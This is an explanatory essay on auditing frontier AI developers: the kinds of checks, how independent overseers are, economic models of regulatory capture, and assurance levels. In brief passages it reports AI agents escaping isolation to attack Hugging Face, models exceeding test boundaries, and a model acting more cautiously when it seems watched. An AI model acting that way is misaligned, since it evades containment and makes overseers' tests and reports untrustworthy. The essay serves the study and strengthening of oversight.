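# Independence and audit frequency in the oversight of frontier AI developers

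## What is checked at frontier AI companies, and by whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders oversee these developers by examining what they build and how they run themselves, then reporting their findings to a regulator, a customer or the public. Non-profit research groups currently do much of this work, consulting firms have begun to do it, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. Nearly all of these overseers depend on the companies they examine. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it, and the developer may also supply the money, the computing power or the list of staff to interview. The two central problems are how an overseer can stay independent of a firm it depends on, and how often it has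 to examine systems that can change within days.

### What there is to check

The obvious thing to check is the model. Evaluators put questions or scenarios to it and analyse the responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capability, for instance whether the model can break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. If a model is very capable in a dangerous field, its developer may add safeguards that make the public version refuse certain requests. An overseer can test these safeguards too, usually by trying to get round them.

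A company could endanger others even if its model passed every one of these tests. A thief might copy the model, so security matters. Staff might use it inside the company for months before its release, and an overseer who waits until then will miss whatever happens in between. Managers facing a launch date may press their own safety team to approve it early, which no test of the model will reveal. For reasons like these, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an overseer should examine the whole company, including its governance records and how it allocates computing power. They want to avoid inferring that a whole company is safe because one part of it tested well.

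### One claim, several ways to check it

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Here, biologists might ask the model to plan or correct laboratory procedures, and score the answers. The questions are hard to choose because they have to cover the steps at which real weapon makers get stuck. A model that does well on general microbiology may only have learned what is in the textbooks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, distinguishes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between outsiders who confirm the developer's testing, by rerunning it or reviewing its design, and outsiders who test the developer's claim with their own methods. Rerunning the tests is most useful when the developer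 reports that the model fell just short of a danger threshold, because a small scoring error could then reverse the conclusion.

An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor of the weapon claim would ask whether staff tested the version that the company released and whether they dropped results that worried them. The auditor would also ask what the company's own safety policy requires at that score, and who decided that the company had met that requirement. An audit may include new evaluations, but the auditor can also find fault with a true claim if the developer had no good reason to make it.

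Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, which they call AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides, while at the top level the auditor can rule out deliberate deception about anything that matters. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the bottom level and think nobody can yet carry out audits at the highest two.

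Inspection is a check by a public official with legal power to enter premises, demand documents and question staff. Because this power comes from statute, rather than from a contract as an auditor's access usually does, an inspector can demand the biology team's test logs even if the company doesn't want to share them. Continuous monitoring gives an overseer a constant supply of evidence through automated records, a permanent presence, or both. For the weapon claim, it might be a running count of the conversations in which users got past the safeguards and obtained advice on pathogens. The terms for these checks are used loosely, though. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), groups evaluation, auditing and verification together as third-party assessment.

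Checks differ in timing as well as in kind. A periodic audit takes place at fixed intervals, such as once a year, while an event-triggered review follows an event such as a new training run, a release or an incident. Brundage and colleagues would use both, along with monitoring, and would choose the timing according to what is being checked. Governance and safety culture change slowly enough for periodic audits, a new release calls for a review, and software can continuously monitor the settings of a live system. They would also attach conditions to every finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. If the developer in the example connected its model to a new tool for planning experiments, the earlier assurance about weapons would lapse until somebody had tested the model with the tool.

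### Who does the checking

Four kinds of overseer were active in late 2026, including non-profit and commercial evaluators. The non-profits include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which among other things measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete; SecureBio, which tests capabilities in biology; and Transluce, which studies how models behave. Commercial evaluators sell tests or tools. Goodfire, for example, uses its own software to analyse the inner workings of models.

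Accounting and consulting firms have large staffs and long experience of examining big companies, and they often do other business with the same clients. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's models through its specialist AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

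Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has promoted laws on private verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer with a background in nuclear power, added that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under scrutiny. A rule barring everyone with a past connection might leave nobody competent to do the work.

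### The chain of delegation

Members of the public cannot check the weapon claim themselves, so they rely on a regulator, who relies on an auditor, who relies on the developer for most of the evidence. Economists call each of these a principal-agent relationship, in which one party acts for another and knows more about how well the job is going.

The further people are from the developer, the less they know about how a model was tested. The developer's biology team knows how many versions of a test it tried, which answers alarmed it and what it left out. The auditor sees only the files the team hands over and hears only what staff choose to mention. The regulator reads the auditor's report, but has trouble telling a thorough audit that found nothing from a lazy one, because the two reports may look much alike. The public gets a summary, perhaps with passages missing. Some of this withholding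 is deliberate and sensible. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for boards and, in some cases, regulators, and shorter or redacted versions for everyone else, because a description of how to defeat a safeguard could help people who want to do so. But this leaves the people who bear the risk with the least information. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could end up doing more to protect AI companies than the public.

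The chain of oversight in AI differs from the one in, say, company accounts in two ways. First, there is often no regulator. State and federal proposals in the United States would add one, but under the prominent arrangements of 2026 the developer deals directly with the evaluator. Second, the developer does not fully understand its own product. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the model answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI-lab employee. Unlike people reading a ledger, even the developer's own staff may therefore be looking at behaviour that their presence has altered.

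### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside evaluators. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control", ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations.

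On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar "employee-like access", and at the end of the month six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. Critics objected almost immediately that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Much of the argument since has been about what counts as "independent".

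### Five parts of independence

Independence here means that the developer does not influence who selects the overseer, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access, or who controls publication. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, addresses most of these but leaves the choice of evaluator to the company.

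A developer that picks its own overseer can pick a lenient one, or drop one that caused it trouble before. OpenAI chose its four assessors and often approves individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

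Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also had a commercial partnership, announced nine months earlier by Anthropic (2025), under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. The open letter would exclude an evaluator with significant other business of this kind. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

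Scope is easy to overlook, because an overseer can honestly answer the question it was given without addressing the one that matters. If the developer in the example asks for a test of only the public version, a clean result doesn't show what staff could do with the unguarded version. METR published a proposal for a broad assessment in October 2026, and OpenAI then agreed to something narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that limit the first phase to one large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities.

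Access covers systems, documents, people and time. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Documents alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

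A developer that controls publication can undo the other four. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A milder form of control is the redaction right, a developer's contractual right to have material removed from an overseer's report before publication. Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the gaps affect its conclusions, a freedom that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, given that the open letter accepts a time-limited right for a few purposes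 such as security and privacy. The harder problem is who decides when the developer and the overseer disagree about a passage.

Personal ties can weaken any of the five. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close relationships with company employees. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between an overseer and a firm it oversees.

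In practice, an organization can also have some of the five parts of independence without the others, so calling it independent tells a reader little unless the report says in what respect. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR took no fees from the developer but needed its approval of the text. Anthropic pays Accenture and promises it access comparable to an employee's.

### Four disputes

People who accept everything above still disagree about who should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Others want public inspectors or evaluators inside the company, and some oppose mandatory audits altogether. People also disagree about who should choose and pay the overseer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators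 at present, and he wants the law to change that.

People also disagree about how often to check, since each extra check takes money and staff time, but findings can go out of date within days. It is also unclear how close inspectors should be to the firm. Chiodo wants auditors to spend more time with people than with documents, but worries that an auditor who has a badge and a desk and enjoys the Friday drinks may eventually come to see the staff almost as friends.

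## How overseers come to serve the firms they oversee

Chiodo fears that auditors may gradually come to see a company's staff as friends. An auditor who does so is moving toward regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. Economists have studied capture since the early 1970s. At first they did not consider friendship. They assumed that officials, firms and voters each pursue their own advantage, and asked whom regulation would serve as a result.

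### Who bids for regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), answered that it usually serves the industry. He treated regulation as something the state supplies and industries buy. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, though people now credit him with the idea.)

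The state can sell an industry the use of its power to coerce. The industry could use this power to get cash, but it will often prefer rules that keep newcomers out, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil. The quota cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though half that sum in cash would have suited the industry just as well. Industries also seek rules that fix prices or hold back rival products. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine.

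Voters may put up with this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses $2, which is less than it would cost to learn about the rule, let alone campaign against it. Each firm gains $20 million and can afford to hire people to work on the rule full time. Each firm would like the other four to pay for the lobbying, but five firms can easily see which of them isn't contributing. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this point about small groups from the economist Mancur Olson.

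Politicians respond more to industries than to the public. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries will face ten efforts to elect someone more obliging, while the people she has saved a few dollars each will hardly notice. In return for regulation, an industry therefore gives a political party the votes and resources it needs. The resources include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

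Sam Peltzman generalised the argument in 1976. In his model, a politician seeking as much support as possible raises an industry's profits only until a further increase would lose more support among consumers than it gained from producers. On this view, an industry gets something from its regulator but seldom everything it wants, and the balance shifts when producers or consumers become easier to organise.

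Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways made mostly short hauls and so competed with trucks directly. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore take the railway's traffic. However, the limits were also looser where the roads were better, as a legislature worried only about road damage would have chosen. Together, the three factors explained about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, "not robust".

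One critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Stigler had cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938, but seven years after he wrote, Congress opened the airlines to competition, which is hard to reconcile with his theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that Peltzman later restated the theory in less absolute terms, while insisting that even rules that make people safer can favour large firms. Opponents of mandatory AI audits also make this claim.

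Frontier AI fits the pattern in one respect, since there are few developers and each has a large stake in its launch dates, while the benefit of a stricter audit is spread over everybody and is uncertain for each person. But Stigler also expected industries to do worse against organised opponents, and AI developers have some, including the campaign groups and researchers who objected to OpenAI's terms for embedded assessment. The larger difficulty is that most overseers of AI are private bodies that do not need votes, so applying his theory requires identifying what else a developer can offer them.

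Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated American railways, since they were responding sensibly to their situation. He argued that reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the railways.

### The supervisor who can hide evidence

The economist Jean Tirole examined the overseer's rewards in a 1986 model of collusion. In the model, a principal, such as a legislature, wants to know something about a firm but cannot find out by itself. It sends a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it and report finding nothing. The principal cannot tell this lie from an honest failure to find evidence.

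Call the firm's gain from silence *G*. If the evidence would delay a product and cost the firm $200 million, then *G* is $200 million, and the firm would pay anything up to that sum to keep the evidence hidden. But it cannot simply transfer the money, because bribery is a crime and disguised payments are wasteful. Let *k* be the fraction of each dollar the firm spends that is of real value to the supervisor. Finally, let *s* be what the supervisor gains by reporting, perhaps through a bonus or a promotion. The supervisor stays honest if

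*s* ≥ *kG*.

If *k* is one tenth, the supervisor in the example needs a reward worth at least $20 million. No public inspector earns close to that, so higher pay alone will fail as a reform when the stakes are this high.

The other two terms may be easier to change. Laws against gifts and bans on later taking a job with the firm both lower *k*. Stigler had already noticed the importance of lawful channels for rewarding officials. He conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a grateful industry can send business to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

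In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) emphasise the remedy of lowering *G*. They find that a government that fears capture should reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. One way is to make a regulated firm's pay depend less on its own performance. The firm then has less to gain from hiding how low its costs are, but it also has less reason to cut them.

An AI regulator would face a similar tradeoff. A developer has a much stronger interest in preventing a bad finding, and the overseer is under more pressure, if that finding would bar a model from release than if it would lead to two more weeks of work on safeguards. But a developer that expects only a two-week delay may take less care in the first place.

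In *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole find that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation made in ignorance of the facts, contrary to Stigler's view that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most for it. This is because a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A group that wants evidence hidden can therefore pay the supervisor to hide it, whereas a group that wants it published can at most pay the supervisor to do the job properly. For AI, this would favour a developer with a dangerous model over the people the model endangers, even if those people could organise and raise as much money.

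The assumption about forgery probably makes the model too optimistic about AI oversight. Evidence from an evaluation may be a set of test results that one competent person would call alarming and another would call inconclusive. It is rarely a document that the overseer must either disclose or destroy. An overseer who wants to please the developer can therefore call the results inconclusive without hiding a file that someone might later find missing.

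### The auditor's choice

Ordinary fees are enough to give an auditor a reason to stay silent. Linda DeAngelo explained how in two 1981 papers, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument step by step in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditors have to learn how a new client works, so the first audit costs them the most. Competing auditors know that later audits will be cheaper, so they bid less than the first one will cost them, and the winner recovers the loss from later fees. The future profits from keeping a client are called the client rent, and a client angry about a report can take them away by hiring another auditor.

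DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to stay independent. If the public learns that the auditor falsely vouched for one client, the others may leave too. The rents it earns from them act as a "collateral bond", which it forfeits if caught. She concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones because they have more to lose.

Here is an invented example. An auditor has found something seriously wrong at a developer and must decide whether to report it. The client rent, *R*, is $15 million. If the auditor reports the problem, there is a 60% chance, *d*, that the developer dismisses it. If the auditor stays silent and the public later learns that its clean report was false, it loses *L*, which is $60 million in damages and lost business. The chance of exposure is *p*. Assuming that the auditor cares only about expected money, it will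 report the problem if

*pL* ≥ *dR*.

Reporting honestly costs the auditor 60% of $15 million, or $9 million. Staying silent costs $6 million if the chance of exposure is 10% and $12 million if it is 20%, so silence is cheaper in the first case and honesty in the second, even though the auditor's character and skill are the same in both. The two options cost the same when the chance of exposure is 15%.

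Starting from the 10% case, a reform can bring about honesty by moving any one of the four numbers far enough:

| Number in the example | Reforms that move it | Honesty pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure, *p* (10%) | Backchecks, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports | above 15% |
| Chance of dismissal, *d* (60%) | Fixed terms, or dismissal only with a regulator's consent | below 40% |
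| Client rent, *R* ($15 million) | Pooled funding, a ban on other business with the client | below $10 million |
| Loss if exposed, *L* ($60 million) | Legal liability, loss of the auditor's licence | above $90 million |

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a regulator orders a backcheck (a second, independent check) of one audit in five, and a backcheck catches a false clean report half the time. This adds a separate 10% chance of exposure and brings the total to 19%, which is enough. A redaction right may lower *p* without anyone noticing, since readers cannot spot a false conclusion if the evidence against it has been redacted. Consulting work for the same client raises *R*.

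In the example, the auditor loses the $60 million at once, but a false report on an AI model might come to light only after an accident years later, when the partner who signed it may have retired. If exposure comes after five years and the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss is worth about $37 million today. Even a 20% chance of exposure then has an expected cost of only about $7.5 million, so the auditor again profits by staying silent.

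The condition covers only an auditor that has already found the problem. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. If an auditor finds half of all serious problems and reports 90% of those it finds, the public has a 45% chance of hearing about any one of them. Stronger penalties for silence may lead auditors to report more of the problems they find but to find fewer, because an auditor that dreads choosing between reporting and staying silent can avoid the choice by not looking very hard. For example, it might accept a narrow scope and still write a truthful report.

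Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown the steep learning curve on which the argument depends, and they find the link between a large bond and the discovery of problems vague. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for leniency in local offices, where it should have been easiest to find. The largest client of each big American accounting firm brought in a trivial share of the firm's work, but the average client made up about 8% of the work of its local office, measured by clients' sales. Among 2,439 companies in financial difficulty, an office was more likely to warn that a company might fail when that company was one of its larger clients. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater lawsuits and embarrassment that follow a bad audit of a prominent company.

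This is evidence that *L* can outweigh *R*, though it comes from a draft that used sales as a stand-in for fees. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the draft to the American securities regulator to argue that a proposed ban on consulting for audit clients lacked supporting evidence. The evidence also comes from an industry with thousands of clients and a long history of lawsuits. Experiments that changed who paid the auditor, described in a later section, produced less reassuring results.

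AI differs most in the number of clients. Suppose every client brings the auditor the same rent, *R*, and an exposed auditor loses all its clients and nothing else. With *n* clients the loss is *nR*, so the size of the rent cancels out and the condition becomes *n* ≥ *d*/*p*, where *d* is the chance of dismissal and *p* the chance of exposure. If these are 60% and 10%, an auditor needs at least six clients for honesty to be in its financial interest. The United States has roughly that many frontier developers, so an evaluator that specialises in them can hardly build up the kind of bond DeAngelo had in mind. If exposure were less likely than 10%, there would not be enough developers in the country. Accenture has far more to lose because it has thousands of clients outside AI, but its training partnership with Anthropic also gives it more than an evaluator's fee to protect. Attracting more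 evaluators would not necessarily help, because competition lowers the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting.

The calculation also applies to non-profits. METR takes no fees from developers, so its *R* is access to their products and unreleased models. A developer can withdraw this access more easily than a fee, and a pool of public money would not replace it.

### Capture without a bribe

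An overseer may also serve a firm without deciding to. The simplest reason is that it relies on the firm for information. A developer decides which tests to run first, what to call the results and which of its staff can explain them. An evaluator who has four days and the developer's slides will tend to ask about what the slides cover. It may disagree with the developer's answers and still accept the developer's view of what matters. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the gap between what industry and regulators know as the conditions that make capture most likely, and frontier AI has all three.

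Overseers may also come to see things as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in a 2013 essay prompted by the financial crisis. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses his account, which describes three sources of influence. People are more readily swayed by those they regard as part of their own group, those in their social networks, and those whose status they consider higher than their own, whether because of money, intellect or something else. An official who would report a bribe may feel no pressure when a famous researcher explains why a worry is naive, because the official experiences this as being persuaded.

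That makes cultural capture hard to fix with the reforms in the table. Even if *d* and *R* are both zero, so that the overseer has nothing to fear from the developer, it may still report that a model is safe because it has come to believe so. Cultural capture reduces the chance of discovering a problem, which is the first half of DeAngelo's definition. In a field as small as AI evaluation, where overseers and the people they oversee may share offices, friends and former employers, an outlook can spread without anybody intending it. Some of that outlook may be correct. Evaluators and developers may agree about a risk because both have looked at the evidence, and an outsider will find it difficult to tell this from deference.

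The hope of a job is an influence somewhere between payment and persuasion, and it can work without an offer. If frontier developers pay several times what a public institute can, a tester who would like to work for one someday has a reason to avoid making enemies there. A ban on gifts would not remove this incentive, because no payment changes hands. A cooling-off period would reduce it, but it would also keep out people with recent knowledge. The hope of a job may not always make people lenient, since a tester might try to impress a future employer by being tough. The evidence on staff who move between regulators and firms comes later, with the evidence on how close an inspector should get to a firm.

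### What studies of AI have found

Wei and colleagues gave the first careful account of how these mechanisms might work in AI policy. They drew a list of 15 ways industry can influence policy from the social-science literature, then interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen interviewees described agenda-setting, by which companies steer discussion toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned company influence on academic research, and nine mentioned company control over the information officials receive. Status, the third of Kwak's channels, came up in seven interviews.

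The experts mainly feared weak regulation or none. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's examples of oil quotas and airline licences, where the industry wanted more rules. Wei and colleagues point out that most people who talk about capture in AI still mean Stigler's version, in which big companies support strict licences that their smaller rivals cannot get. They add that some companies making this accusation have their own interests at stake.

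Private overseers do most of the checking in AI, and one of the 15 mechanisms concerns them. Wei and colleagues call it private regulator capture, meaning industry influence over auditors or standards bodies, and they recommend funding from outside the industry. It is not among the six channels their interviewees raised most often, but that may only be because the interviews took place before developers had evaluators inside their offices.

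The interviews show what 17 informed people believed. Nobody on the list of interviewees spoke for an AI company, and experts who already worry about corporate influence may be more willing to give an interview about it. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, so the idea is familiar, but the interviews don't measure how often agenda-setting succeeds.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to develop a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim". Two team members then read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The team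 found 249 instances, half of which involved just ten of the mechanisms. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind among these ten was evasion of the law, either by disregarding it or by straining its meaning. About half the articles contained an argument that served to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each mechanism is. On first reading, the two annotators marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but disagreement on that scale suggests that another pair might have reached different totals. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of those from Reuters. For the revolving door,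 the movement of people between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. A range of 3% to 40% gives little idea of how common lobbying is, and lobbyists also try to stay out of the news. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and say that their study is descriptive and cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome.

The list also stretches the concept of capture. A company that ignores copyright law may have no influence over the people who enforce it. Counting such violations as capture raises the total without showing whether an overseer has come to serve the company.

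Spending figures are firmer, though they measure the industry's effort and not its success. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had many other interests in the result, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on AI policy. A clearer case is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stigler would have expected such spending from firms with so much at stake.

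### Telling capture from influence

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people diagnose capture far too readily. When a regulator does something a company likes, observers conclude that the company controls it, but the regulator may have been short of staff or made an honest mistake, or the company may have been right. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. The distinction affects the remedy, because someone who mistakes weak capture for strong capture will want to abolish a regulator that only needs reform.

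They set three conditions for calling a regulator captured. The accuser should say what policy would serve the public interest, specifically enough for others to dispute it. The accuser should then show that actual policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, there should be evidence that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

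The AI studies meet only some of these requirements. Wei and colleagues adapt their definition of capture from Carpenter's work, and it requires both a bad outcome and industry influence behind it. But they leave open which outcomes count as bad, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, and they do not follow any single policy from proposal to result. Birhane and colleagues collect many examples of companies acting to get their way, which bears on the third requirement, but they do not compare policy before and after. Neither study establishes that a particular overseer of AI has been captured, though both suggest where to look for capture.

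The test is easier to apply to a single decision, such as OpenAI's decision to accept a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, than to a whole industry. METR's proposal could serve as the standard of what the public needs, although METR has its own reasons for wanting wide access. The terms did move in OpenAI's favour, at least for the first phase. The case is incomplete on the third requirement. OpenAI may have narrowed the scope to avoid awkward findings or to protect its security and trade secrets, and the published terms are consistent with either. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which, and an evaluator working under contract has no power to demand them.

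## Private auditors supervised by the state

An evaluator working under contract sees only what the developer agrees to show. A legislature can change that without sending in its own inspectors. It can require developers to hire private auditors and open their files to them, and it can empower a public body to punish auditors who do the job badly. Accountants have audited listed American companies on roughly these terms since 2002, and American legislators borrowed from this arrangement when they wrote AI audit laws in 2026.

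### Why not leave auditing to the government?

The main argument for private auditors is that they can recruit qualified staff more easily than governments can. People who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities could also earn a great deal by helping to build one, and governments struggle to hire and keep them. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments are slow to adapt when the technology changes. A private audit firm can raise salaries when it needs to and pass the cost on to developers, so taxpayers only have to fund the supervision.

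Another argument for private auditors is that they limit the government's power over developers. Governments write and enforce the rules on AI, and have their own national-security plans for it. If they also did all the auditing, an administration could be lenient with a developer it liked or punish one that had refused it a favour, and nobody outside government would have seen the evidence. Brundage and colleagues prefer to divide the work among bodies with different incentives and different ways of failing.

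A bad audit firm is also easier to replace than a bad government agency. If a firm misses something obvious, the supervisor can bar it and its clients can move to a competitor, whereas a failing agency usually has no competitor.

None of this works without the supervisor. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and to penalise negligent or misleading audits. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the supervisor makes honesty pay by raising *p*, the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L*, what the auditor then loses. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and so would gain from a market in audits.)

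### Why the auditor should look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make an "abstraction error," their term for judging a whole company by one part of it.

An auditor may confirm a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but only for the public version. The developer also has research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions, and one of those may give the help that the public version refuses. Even if the model stays the same, an engineer may loosen a filter or connect a search tool after the audit, so that the tested system is no longer the one in use. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may also carry it out when other software breaks the request into harmless-looking steps. Finally, the public product may be well guarded while the computers that store the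 model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are not. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without any of its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware matters because training a large model takes many chips running for a long time. If a developer cannot account for how its chips were used, it may have trained a model that it hasn't disclosed, or it may not know what its own staff are doing. Governance matters partly because it affects how far the auditor should trust everything else; for example, a safety report deserves less trust if its writer would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

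Such a wide scope reduces the depth of an audit. A team with two months could examine one model properly, but if it had to cover the whole company in that time, it might only skim that model. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will cover only one part of a company, provided that the auditor states its conclusions in relation to the company as a whole.

### Four levels of confidence

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. For this purpose, Brundage and colleagues define AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how long the audit lasts and what the auditor can see, among other things.

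| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it can catch | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside with safeguards on or off; some documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
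| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
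| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced visits and physical tests of chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The conclusions an auditor could honestly sign differ by level. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that it had found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. At AAL-3, it could say that it knew of every training run above an agreed size.

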